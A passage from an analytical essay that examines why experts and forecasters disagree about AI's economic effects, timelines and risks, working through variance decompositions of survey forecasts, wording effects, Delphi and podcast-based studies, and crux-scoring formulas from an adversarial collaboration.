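| Cautious forecaster | 10% | 6.0% | 2.4% |

Overall, the bold forecaster expects growth of 4.4% and the cautious one 2.8%. If both gave rapid AI a 25% chance, they would expect 3.5% and 3.3%, so nearly all of their disagreement about growth comes from how likely they think rapid AI is. Both are fairly sure what growth would be in each scenario, with standard deviations of 0.9 points if AI progress is rapid and 0.6 if it isn't.

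The next table lists the four parts in the order they appear in the formula, with each part's share of the total variance in the example and in two sets of economists' forecasts.

| Part | Where the spread comes from | Invented example | GDP growth, 2025–2029 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within scenarios | Each forecaster would be unsure of the outcome even if they knew the scenario | 8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
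| Disagreement within scenarios | Forecasters expect different outcomes from the same scenario | 3% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty about the scenario | Each forecaster is unsure which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | Forecasters give the scenarios different probabilities | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The real economists' forecasts show almost the opposite pattern to those of the invented forecasters. Most of the spread in their growth forecasts comes from uncertainty each economist would still have even if they knew how far AI had progressed. Disagreement between economists accounts for about a sixth of the spread, and nearly all of it is about growth within a given scenario.

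The same ranking holds for every group and every outcome in the decomposition, which also covers household income, unemployment and wealth inequality. Disagreement about the scenario accounts for at most 0.8% of the variance, and disagreement within scenarios for at least 7%.

AI experts' forecasts of labor force participation in 2050 are the only case in which a group's disagreement outweighs its uncertainty. Disagreement within scenarios makes up 62% of the variance in these forecasts. If AI progresses rapidly, a quarter of these experts expect participation of about 44% or less, and another quarter expect it to stay near today's level or higher, at 61% or more.

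### The effect of rapid AI on growth

The tiny figure for disagreement about the scenario depends heavily on how much respondents expect rapid AI to change growth. The paper doesn't discuss this dependence, but it follows from the formula. Let *p* be a forecaster's probability of rapid AI, and let Δ be the gap between average expected growth with rapid AI and without it. (These averages give more weight to people who think the scenario likelier.) The last two parts are then

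$$\text{uncertainty about the scenario}=\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]\,\Delta^2$$

$$\text{disagreement about the scenario}=\operatorname{Var}(p)\,\Delta^2$$

In the invented example, the two probabilities are each 15 percentage points from their average, and the gap is 5.4 percentage points of growth. Disagreement about the scenario therefore contributes (0.15 × 5.4)<sup>2</sup>, or about 0.65, to the total variance of 6.05, which is 11% of it.

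The published totals for economists imply that their probabilities of rapid AI have a standard deviation of about 8 points, and that the gap between growth with and without rapid AI is about 1 point. Differences in probability therefore account for (0.08 × 1)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.006, of a total variance of 2.2, which is 0.3%. Economists at the top and bottom quartiles give rapid AI probabilities of 20% and 7%, a difference that changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. The quartiles of the overall growth forecasts are 2% and 3%, so something else must explain most of that one-point difference.

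Disagreement about AI progress would have contributed less than disagreement within scenarios even if half the economists had been certain of rapid AI and the other half certain that it wouldn't happen. With a one-point gap between scenarios, its contribution would have been only about two-thirds as large. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asked similar questions in February 2026, the median economist gave rapid AI a 20% chance instead of 10% but forecast the same overall growth of 2.5%.

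Suppose instead that all the economists thought rapid AI would add 20 points to growth, and their other answers stayed the same. Disagreement about the scenario would then make up almost 90% of all their disagreement. It still wouldn't dominate the total variance, because each economist would be extremely unsure whether to expect ordinary or explosive growth. The two kinds of disagreement would be equal if the economists all thought rapid AI would add about 7 points.

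Cunningham's claim could therefore hold for people who all accept a model like Korinek and Suh's, in which full automation adds about 16 points to growth, but it doesn't hold for the economists in the survey, who expect a much smaller effect.

But adding more optimists to the sample wouldn't necessarily have supported Cunningham. In this invented example, sceptics give rapid AI progress a 10% chance and think it would add 1 percentage point to growth. Optimists give it a 50% chance and think it would add 20 points. Both groups expect growth of 2.3% without it. The table shows expected growth for each combination of views.

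| | 10% chance of rapid AI | 50% chance of rapid AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Rapid AI adds 1 point** | 2.4% (sceptics) | 2.8% |
| **Rapid AI adds 20 points** | 4.3% | 12.3% (optimists) |

The sceptics' forecast would rise by 0.4 points if they became convinced only that rapid AI was likely, and by 1.9 points if they became convinced only that it would have huge effects. They would close the other 7.6 points of the gap only if they changed both views. In a sample with equal numbers of each camp, the four-part decomposition would attribute 57% of the disagreement to differing views on AI's effects and 43% to differing views on the probability of rapid AI.

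Cunningham's explanation works only if both camps accept the 20-point effect. Whether AI that can do most tasks adds 1 point to growth or 20 is largely an economic question.

### What the scenarios leave open

The survey's dates make a small gap likely. Its scenarios describe AI at the *end* of 2030, but its "2030" growth forecasts cover 2025 to 2029. Someone could expect AI to transform the economy as soon as it reaches the abilities in the rapid scenario and still, without contradiction, forecast a small effect for those years.

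The forecasts for 2045–2049 avoid this problem, and the implied gap is still only about 1.4 points. But the scenarios don't specify what happens to AI between 2030 and 2050. If one economist expects progress to stop in 2031 and another expects it to continue for 20 years, their growth forecasts will differ because they disagree about AI. The decomposition counts this as disagreement within a scenario, and Karger and colleagues interpret disagreement within a scenario as disagreement about economic effects.

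Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a blog post by one of the participating superforecasters, gives an example. On nearly the same questions in another survey, the blogger gave slow progress a 3% chance, moderate progress 48% and rapid progress 49%, and forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. Whether progress was moderate or rapid had only a modest effect on this forecast. In both scenarios, the blogger expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s, perhaps a couple of years apart. Much of the blogger's disagreement with the median economist about 2050 would therefore count as economic, even though it depends on what AI will be able to do after 2030.

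The decomposition also combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario, because respondents gave full distributions only for rapid progress and overall. It therefore leaves out the economists' widest disagreement about AI, which is how likely slow progress is. The middle half of their estimates runs from 17% to 60%. But their median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress differ by only 0.6 percentage points, so counting this disagreement separately would probably raise the share attributed to AI progress from 0.3% to no more than about 2%.

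Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different AI capabilities when considering the same scenario. Each description combines research, software, creative work and robots, and real progress could be fast in some of these areas and slow in others. One person might also imagine AI that barely meets the threshold for rapid progress, while another imagines AI far beyond it. The researchers think these differences had a limited effect, because the respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

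Disagreement within scenarios also includes disagreement about other things that affect growth. If two economists both think AI will have no effect, but one expects 1.5% growth and the other 2.5% because they disagree about immigration, the decomposition still counts the difference as disagreement within scenarios.

Disagreement within the slow and moderate scenarios contributes more to the total variance than disagreement within the rapid one, although the paper's abstract attributes most disagreement to the economic effects of "highly capable AI systems". Of the 16.1% of variance that comes from disagreement within scenarios, the slow and moderate scenarios together contribute 10.5 percentage points and the rapid scenario contributes 5.6. For participation in 2050, the slow and moderate scenarios contribute 32 of the 40 points. Economists disagree more about growth with rapid AI (a standard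 deviation of about 0.9 points, compared with 0.5 otherwise), but the rapid scenario counts for less in the total because it has a low probability.

A better test would subtract each person's growth forecast with slow AI from their forecast with rapid AI. This would remove most disagreement about immigration, ageing and trade, since those affect both forecasts. Respondents gave a median for every scenario, so Karger and colleagues already have the data for this.

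### Who took part, and whose answers counted

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited. Only two belonged to the group of especially well-known economists, which included Nobel Prize winners. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and continent changed the results little, but it can't correct for differences in how people who answered and people who didn't think about AI.

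Bayesian Investor suspects that the AI company employees willing to spend hours on a survey were the ones who expected AI to have the least impact. Before removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,209 industry professionals on their invitation lists, and 30 completed the survey. There is no direct evidence that the others were more optimistic, but the low response rate makes it risky to treat the 27 who remained in the sample as representative.

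The decomposition also leaves out some respondents. Suppose someone gives rapid AI a 40% chance and is very unsure how fast the economy would grow in that scenario, but is very sure how fast it will grow overall. These answers are consistent only if growth in the other scenarios has negative variance, which is impossible. Karger and colleagues dropped such cases from this analysis. They report in the text that this removed 11% to 21% of economists' distributions, depending on the question, but the table in their appendix shows about 6% to 16%. For the public, the table shows up to 42%.

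People who give rapid AI a high probability are more likely to fail this consistency test, because their forecast for that scenario has more weight in the overall forecast their answers imply. Dropping their answers probably reduced the measured disagreement about AI progress. But with a one-point gap, restoring them probably would not have changed which kind of disagreement was larger.

The treatment of extreme forecasts could matter more. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% a year in the pooled distributions so that a few outliers wouldn't dominate the variance. Some experts forecast growth well above that, and the 90th percentile of the AI experts' pooled distribution reaches the cap. Because of the cap, a gap of 20 points couldn't have appeared in this analysis, whatever respondents forecast.

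The researchers also suspect that respondents relied too heavily on past growth, because the survey displayed historical data prominently next to each question. Bayesian Investor makes the same criticism and expects many of the forecasts to be too cautious by a factor of about 10.

### Different structures or different numbers

If economists mainly disagree about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, they may be using different models or putting different numbers into the same one. The decomposition can't distinguish these two possibilities, but respondents also explained their forecasts in writing. Karger and colleagues used a language model to identify common themes in the explanations and checked the themes by hand.

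The most common reason economists gave for modest growth was slow and uneven adoption. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. Most disagreement about adoption is over a parameter, such as whether it takes 10 years or 30.

Bayesian Investor thinks the usual models of adoption stop working over longer periods. If AI can start and run new companies, it won't have to wait for existing firms to reorganise, and hiring will no longer limit how fast companies grow. The speed of adoption would then depend on what AI can do. This is a disagreement about model structure, because it adds a link between AI progress and its economic effects, which the survey is meant to separate.

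Another economist, whom Bayesian Investor quotes, expects AI to add most to growth while industries are adopting it and much less once adoption is complete. This view models AI's effect as a gain in the level of output. Faster AI progress can then even lower the growth forecast for 2045–2049, because the boom may already be over.

*Machines of Mind* by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, one of the forecasts on Cunningham's list, shows how much this choice can matter. It assumes that AI makes cognitive workers, who produce about 60% of output, 30% more productive over ten years, for a total gain of 18%. One version adds a permanent percentage point to yearly growth because those workers also produce more innovation. Without that point, AI would have no effect on growth in the late 2040s. That point is about as large as the whole effect on growth that the surveyed economists expect from rapid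 AI.

The people who forecast the fastest growth seem to include innovation more often. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that the top fifth of growth forecasters tended to emphasise scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh any demographic or political problems. Karger and colleagues found that people with lower forecasts wrote more about economic and political obstacles.

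Economists also mentioned physical bottlenecks, such as the years it takes to build power stations, data centres and robot factories. These could be parameters in a model like *GATE*, which already includes investment in chips, but Acemoglu's formula has no place for them. An economist who expects regulation to delay adoption by five years can represent that by changing one number in a model. But some respondents expected very rapid progress to cause unrest, war or a loss of control over AI, any of which could reduce output. Representing their view requires a model in which more capable AI can both raise and lower growth.

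Superforecasters most often started from historical growth rates, a method with no explicit model of AI. The themes therefore include differences in both model structure and parameter choices, but counting how often people mention a reason doesn't show how much it changed their forecasts.

The survey's other questions provide some more evidence. The table compares median forecasts for the late 2040s or 2050 with rapid AI.

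| | Work hours in which people use generative AI | TFP growth | Labour productivity growth | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 62% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 60% | 2.5% | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 33% | 2.2% | 3.5% | 4.0% |

Economists and AI experts expect almost the same level of use and the same TFP growth, but their GDP forecasts differ by 1.8 points. AI experts apparently expect more investment in machines for each worker, or a smaller fall in the amount of work people do. Superforecasters expect about half as much use of AI as economists do but slightly faster GDP growth. Disagreement about adoption therefore doesn't seem to explain the differences between these groups. (The comparison is rough, because a group's medians for separate questions needn't fit together, and hours of AI-assisted work don't include work that machines do without people.)

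### Can standard models produce the economists' forecasts?

In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft essay written after the survey came out, Cunningham considers the survey's rapid scenario close to AGI, meaning AI that can do every human task. If AGI is a perfect substitute for workers, 100 million human-equivalent AIs that doubled in number every year would soon outnumber the human workforce. With a labour share of two-thirds and no new machines, each doubling of the workforce would multiply output by 2<sup>2/3</sup>, or about 1.6. (The draft gives an increase of only a third, which is too low for that labour share.) Investment would also increase, and output would eventually double every year.

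Slow adoption wouldn't reduce this to 3.5%. Cunningham supposes that the economy takes 20 years to close half of the gap between actual and potential output. If potential output doubles every year, actual output will still more than double in five years, because even a small fraction of such a large gap is a lot of growth. To keep growth that low, regulation would have to hold output further and further below its potential. In this model, no plausible speed of adoption gives the economists' forecasts, so the economists must be using a different model or imagining less capable AI.

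Cunningham also considers one defence of the economists' moderate growth forecasts, that AGI might either help or harm the economy. If that explained the forecasts, the economists' 10th-percentile growth forecasts should be lower with rapid AI progress. But their median 10th-percentile forecast for the late 2040s is higher with rapid progress, at 1.0% compared with 0.4% overall.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the divergence largely to economists' belief that bottlenecks seriously limit growth. That would be a difference in model structure, at least compared with Cunningham's model, in which AI can replace people completely. Cunningham replies that if people are still a bottleneck, AGI hasn't arrived. But the rapid scenario only requires AI to surpass people at *most* tasks, so an economist can accept it and still expect bottlenecks.

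Bottlenecks alone probably don't explain why the surveyed economists expect so little extra growth from rapid AI. Even with the tightest possible bottlenecks, output would double if half of all tasks became free. Over 20 years, that would add about 3.5 percentage points a year to growth, more than twice what they expect.

The condition about cost may explain more. The scenario requires AI only to be as cheap as people are today. In Jones and Tonetti's model, switching to machines at that cost brings no immediate gain. An economist using this model could accept that AI will have every ability in the rapid scenario and still forecast modest growth. Karger and colleagues didn't ask how much cheaper than people AI would eventually become, so we can't tell how many of the economists were reasoning this way and how many expected firms to adopt AI slowly.

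## Surveys on timelines and risk

Most surveys of AI experts ask only for a date or a probability, whereas Karger and colleagues also asked what the forecast depends on. These surveys can still show how widely experts disagree, and some also measured how much the wording of a question affects the answers.

### Wording effects in timeline surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. One random group estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and another estimated the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this level for all tasks by 2047 and for all occupations by 2116.

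Both questions asked respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Consistent forecasts would therefore put the date for occupations no later than the date for tasks, but in the survey it was 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had also found gaps of more than 60 years.

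Grace and colleagues don't know why forecasts differed between the task and occupation questions. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after questions about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have considered adoption despite instructions not to.

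Whatever the reason, the gap doesn't come from experts having different model structures or parameter values. Chance decided who got which question, so both groups should contain about the same mix of models and numbers. (Each wording may bring a different model to mind, but then the same person would be using two models.)

A second experiment in the same survey varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents received probabilities and supplied years, while the other half received years and supplied probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the raw answers. Respondents who were asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every task gave a median answer of 20 years, but those who were asked for the chance within 40 years also gave a median of 50%.

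These effects are large even compared with the disagreement among respondents. The table shows how many years respondents expected until a 50% chance of full automation, when asked for a number of years.

| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Every occupation | 20 | 70 | 200 |

The median answer about occupations is later than the 85th percentile for tasks. A researcher with typical views who was asked about occupations could look like an extreme sceptic next to colleagues who were asked about tasks.

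The percentiles also allow a rough estimate of how much each source of disagreement contributes to the variance. If the logarithms of the answers follow a bell curve and the two questions contribute equal numbers of answers, the choice between tasks and occupations would account for about 27% of the variance, and differences among people who answered the same question for the other 73%. By the same method, the choice between asking for years and asking for probabilities would account for about 12% of the variance in answers about tasks.

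Wording mattered much less when Grace and colleagues asked about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The average probability was 16.2% for "future AI advances" causing it and 19.4% for "human inability to control" AI causing it, even though the second is only one of the ways the first could happen. A third version, limited to the next 100 years, averaged 14.4%. Answers to each version had a standard deviation of 22 to 26 points, so the differences in wording account for less than 1% of the variance.

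Other changes to a risk question can shift estimates far more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on whether they had seen examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers may be less suggestible, but Grace and colleagues didn't test that in their survey.

The headline dates also mix disagreement with uncertainty, because they come from averaging everyone's probabilities. A 50% average could mean that everyone is unsure, or that half the experts are certain of one thing and half of the opposite. Adamczewski finds something close to the second pattern. One large group of respondents thinks full automation of occupations is nearly certain to be feasible by 2100, and another gives it almost no chance. Few respondents seem to realise how widely opinions vary, since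 only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel that surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* says the project will run for three years, which lets it follow the same people as AI changes. The surveys also ask for reasons. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation.

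The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the eighth survey, from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

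The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't, these medians imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rising to 50% only in the late 2050s.

The two groups' medians are three years apart, while the typical expert gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming it comes this century. Uncertainty inside one forecaster's head is therefore much larger than the difference between the groups. (Medians hide disagreement within each group, though, so this doesn't show that the experts agree with one another.)

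Individuals also changed their minds more than the averages suggest. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. But 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by as much.

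One question concerns METR's 80% time horizon, an input to the timeline models, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave even odds of reaching 8 hours by 2030. The first forecast implies a doubling about every seven months. The second implies that later doublings will take at least 29 months each, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland start from a doubling time of about four months. Either the typical expert expects a sharp slowdown, or respondents made the two forecasts without connecting them. The median superforecaster expected the horizon to reach 8 hours in 2028.

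The panel has also had problems with wording. One early question used the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios that also appear in the economists' survey. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objects that respondents had to choose one of the three, even if they expected less progress than the slow scenario describes. Other questions allowed very low forecasts, so if many respondents felt forced into the slow scenario, their answers to those questions should show it.

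A separate complaint led the institute to correct its report. The question had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge AI progress. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 25% of the panel to misjudge it and choose "rapid", so that forecast doesn't mean they give rapid progress a 25% chance.

### Two outlooks on AI risk

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, mostly academics who had published machine-learning research, to find out what shapes experts' views of AI risk. About 10% of those contacted took part. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight technical concepts and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

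Many respondents didn't know the main ideas in AI safety. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Even for the alignment problem, which is how to make AI reliably pursue human values, a third had at most heard of the name.

The answers formed two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" outlook tended to think that AI won't have its own goals, that we can switch it off if it misbehaves, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those with the "uncontrollable agent" outlook expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. This looks like a difference in model structure, because someone who sees AI as a tool has no reason to include the AI's own goals as a possible cause of catastrophe.

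But the group averages suggest that the main disagreement is about control. On Field's scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 3.7 and academics 3.4 on whether self-preservation drives will emerge. On whether we can always turn misbehaving AI off, safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9. Carlsmith's reviewers and Bates's respondents also disagreed strongly about whether people could contain a misbehaving AI. Field's comparison is fragile, however, because the published averages imply that only about seven safety researchers answered, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

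Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence for this is weak. Although people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, the correlation was only −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variance. It could also arise because worried people read more about safety. Field had respondents read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed. Reading a short text is a poor substitute for studying the research, but if lack of information were the main reason for scepticism, we might expect the texts to have had more effect.

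### Mapping arguments from podcasts

Experts often explain their views in public, so researchers can study their reasons without a survey. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently broke each guest's views on AI into conclusions and the premises supporting them, including premises the guest had left unstated. A third model compared the two analyses and produced the final version.

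The models then paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. For existential risk, this gave 9,182 pairs, and in 82% of them the two conclusions contradicted each other. In each contradictory pair, the models looked for the premises that clashed and separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were resolved. The table shows the average share of each kind.

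| Kind of disagreement | Example | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | Can helpful AIs make failures recoverable? | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecasts | Will AI's abilities grow gradually? | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Current or past facts | Does the history of countermeasures apply to AI? | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Values | Is human company worth more than an AI's? | 11% | 7% | 33% |

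(Most of the remainder concerns definitions. The 33% is a share of all disagreements about relationships, including those that depend on others.)

When guests disagreed about existential risk, they disagreed over causes almost four times as often as over values. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and defensive AIs to counter harmful ones, while Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee permanent control and that there would be no second chance.

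Some of this could reflect the fact that guests talk about values less than about facts and causes. Koçak and colleagues partly address this by comparing disagreements with the premises available to disagree about. Causal premises made up 29% of the premises on existential risk but 40% of the root disagreements, while values made up 17% of premises and 11% of disagreements. The models also had to infer about two-fifths of the value premises, because guests hadn't stated them. If they missed many others, the study understates moral disagreement. (The adversarial collaboration between sceptical and concerned forecasters, which gave people months to bring up such differences, also found little moral conflict.)

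The 40% doesn't measure how much of the disagreement about AI risk is structural. Causal premises resemble model structure, but two people can agree that defensive AI helps and still disagree about how much, which is a parameter. The study classifies whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up as a forecast, and people could disagree about that because their models differ in structure or in parameters. The study also counts every disagreement equally, even though resolving one might change a guest's probability of catastrophe by 50 percentage points and resolving another by only one.

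Two doctoral students checked the extracted arguments and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. They had found more problems in an earlier version, and the second check reused the same 30 summaries, so the method might work less well on new material. Accurate extraction also doesn't guarantee that the models classified the disagreements correctly. One host chose all the guests, and they were speaking to a general audience. They might have argued differently with one another.

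### Repeated rounds of questions

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This should remove disagreements that come only from misunderstandings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, mostly answering only about those they knew well.

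By the end, the experts largely agreed that AI users and the general public were most vulnerable to harm, and that governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI had the most responsibility for preventing it. Agreement was strongest for extreme ratings. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median rating of "moderately vulnerable".

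Part of that contrast comes from the definition of consensus, which required at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median and a majority to be equal to it. On a five-point scale, the median can be 5 only if at least half the experts choose 5, but it can be 3 when far fewer than half choose 3, so the majority requirement is much harder to meet in the middle of the scale. Some of the agreement in the last round may also have existed from the start, so a consensus there doesn't show that the discussion produced it.

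The experts remained sharply divided over the probability of catastrophe, which the study defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. On average, they gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took additional precautions. The confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% reflects the precision of that average, not the range of opinion. With about 120 experts rating this risk, an interval that wide implies that their estimates had a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points.

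That is about as large as the spread in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, who answered without seeing anyone else's reasons. The questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but three rounds of discussion didn't bring the experts close to a common number.

Different expectations about policy probably don't explain most of the spread. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions, their average probability for dangerous capabilities fell by only about 10 points, to 12%.

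Some of the remaining disagreement may come from wording. An expert thinking of financial losses could reasonably give a much higher probability than one thinking of deaths, because $100 billion of damage is far more likely than a million deaths. Other disagreements seem more fundamental. In comments on AI that pursues its own goals, some experts called the danger implausible with current designs, while others thought it was unlikely but could become catastrophic very quickly. These positions resemble the two outlooks in Field's survey. Saeri and colleagues also point out that there is no historical record for estimating such risks, and suggest adversarial collaboration as a next step.

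### The missing intermediate questions

To separate differences in model structure from differences in parameters, researchers need the numbers each expert would put into a model, as well as the expert's date or probability and reasons. They can then check whether those numbers lead to the expert's answer.

For example, suppose an expert thinks that AI's time horizon is three hours, that it doubles every six months, and that AGI requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year. Reaching that horizon takes 9.4 doublings, or a little under five years. If the expert expects AGI in 2050, something outside this model must account for most of the wait. But when two experts' forecasts do follow from their numbers, they can use the model to find out which number explains the difference between their dates, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did.

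In the 2025 journal version of their paper on the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report asking how much of the distance to human-level performance each researcher's own field had covered since they joined it. If a field had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the rest would take 20 more at the same pace. Projected this way, the median time remaining was 19 years. This is close to the survey's 24 years for every task and far from its 93 for every occupation, so the task question may better match what researchers think about their own fields.

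The survey also asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much of various inputs, such as research effort or funding. Answers like these could help explain why people give different dates. But to keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues showed most questions to only some respondents, so fewer people's answers can be compared across questions.

Researchers have occasionally asked for conditional forecasts of this kind. In METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate and how it would affect society under several hypothetical conditions. Eighteen people are too few to measure how much each step contributes to disagreement among experts in general. A panel as large as the institute's monthly one could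 measure this if the same people answered every question in the chain.

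## Adversarial collaborations

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together on a study to find out where and why they differ. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one about AI risk in 2023. It asked participants for an overall forecast, the chances of many smaller events, and how each event would change their overall forecast. Very few surveys have asked the same people for all three.

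### The tournament that revealed the gap

The institute had measured the disagreement a year earlier, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part between June and October 2022. They considered risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that they ran the project because people in policy debates assume these risks are big enough to matter but rarely say what probability they are starting from.

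The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers blamed the tournament for this, suspecting that many participants had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk and that some of the "experts" knew little about them.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) tested that suspicion in a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, for which they recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. (*Risk Analysis* 45(12) published a version in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.) Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to give more than 10%.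 Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, suggested the first candidates.

This recruitment made the gap much wider. The tournament's medians differ by a factor of eight, while the two new groups started at 0.10% and 25%, a factor of 250. (The question also changed slightly. It now covered any "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.)

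The participants worked on the project through April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which both tried to summarise the other's view and then think of cruxes. A crux was a question whose answer, usually available by 2030, would change someone's forecast of the risk.

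Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks the organisers turned the most promising ones into forecasting questions, 33 in all, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. Four questions got about an hour each.

By the end, the sceptics' median had risen to 0.12%, though their average forecast had fallen from 0.54% to 0.46%. The concerned group's median had fallen to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said their reason was the growing attention to AI risk among governments and the public. GPT-4 had come out in March, and the small convergence in medians came partly from the news.

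### Scoring a crux

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions with two scores. The **value of information** (VOI) is how much one person expects to learn about the main question, *U*, from the answer to a smaller question, *C*:

$$\text{VOI}=P(C)\,D\bigl(P(U\mid C)\,\|\,P(U)\bigr)+P(\text{not }C)\,D\bigl(P(U\mid\text{not }C)\,\|\,P(U)\bigr)$$

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\log_{10}\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

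*D* measures how much accuracy a forecaster would lose, on average, by giving a probability of *q* when the right probability is *p*. For consistent forecasts, this is the same as the mutual information that Hickman and Agrawal use to rank questions in an expert's diagram, except that *D* uses base-10 logarithms instead of base 2.

The **value of discrimination** (VOD) is how much closer together two people should be once they know the answer. If their probabilities are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is *J*(*a*, *b*) = *D*(*a*‖*b*) + *D*(*b*‖*a*), and

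$$\text{VOD}=J(a,b)-\bigl[w\,J(a_{C},b_{C})+(1-w)\,J(a_{\text{not }C},b_{\text{not }C})\bigr]$$

The subscripts mark each person's forecast after a yes or a no. The weight *w* combines their two probabilities for *C* by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A positive score means they should converge, and a negative score means they should diverge.

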